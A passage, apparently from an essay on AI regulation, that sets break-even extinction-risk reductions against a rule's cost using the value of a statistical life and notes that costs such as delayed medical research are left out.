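| 1 in 80 million | 100 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | $125 billion |

At the American valuation of a life, the rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80 million. Anyone who thinks the danger is real and the rule would work should find that easy to believe, but a person who considers extinction from AI practically impossible can reject the rule without applying a double standard.

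The table leaves out deaths caused by the rule itself, such as those from delayed medical research. Critics who argue for leniency on these grounds need an estimate of how many people the delay would kill, and they can't get one from the number of road deaths.
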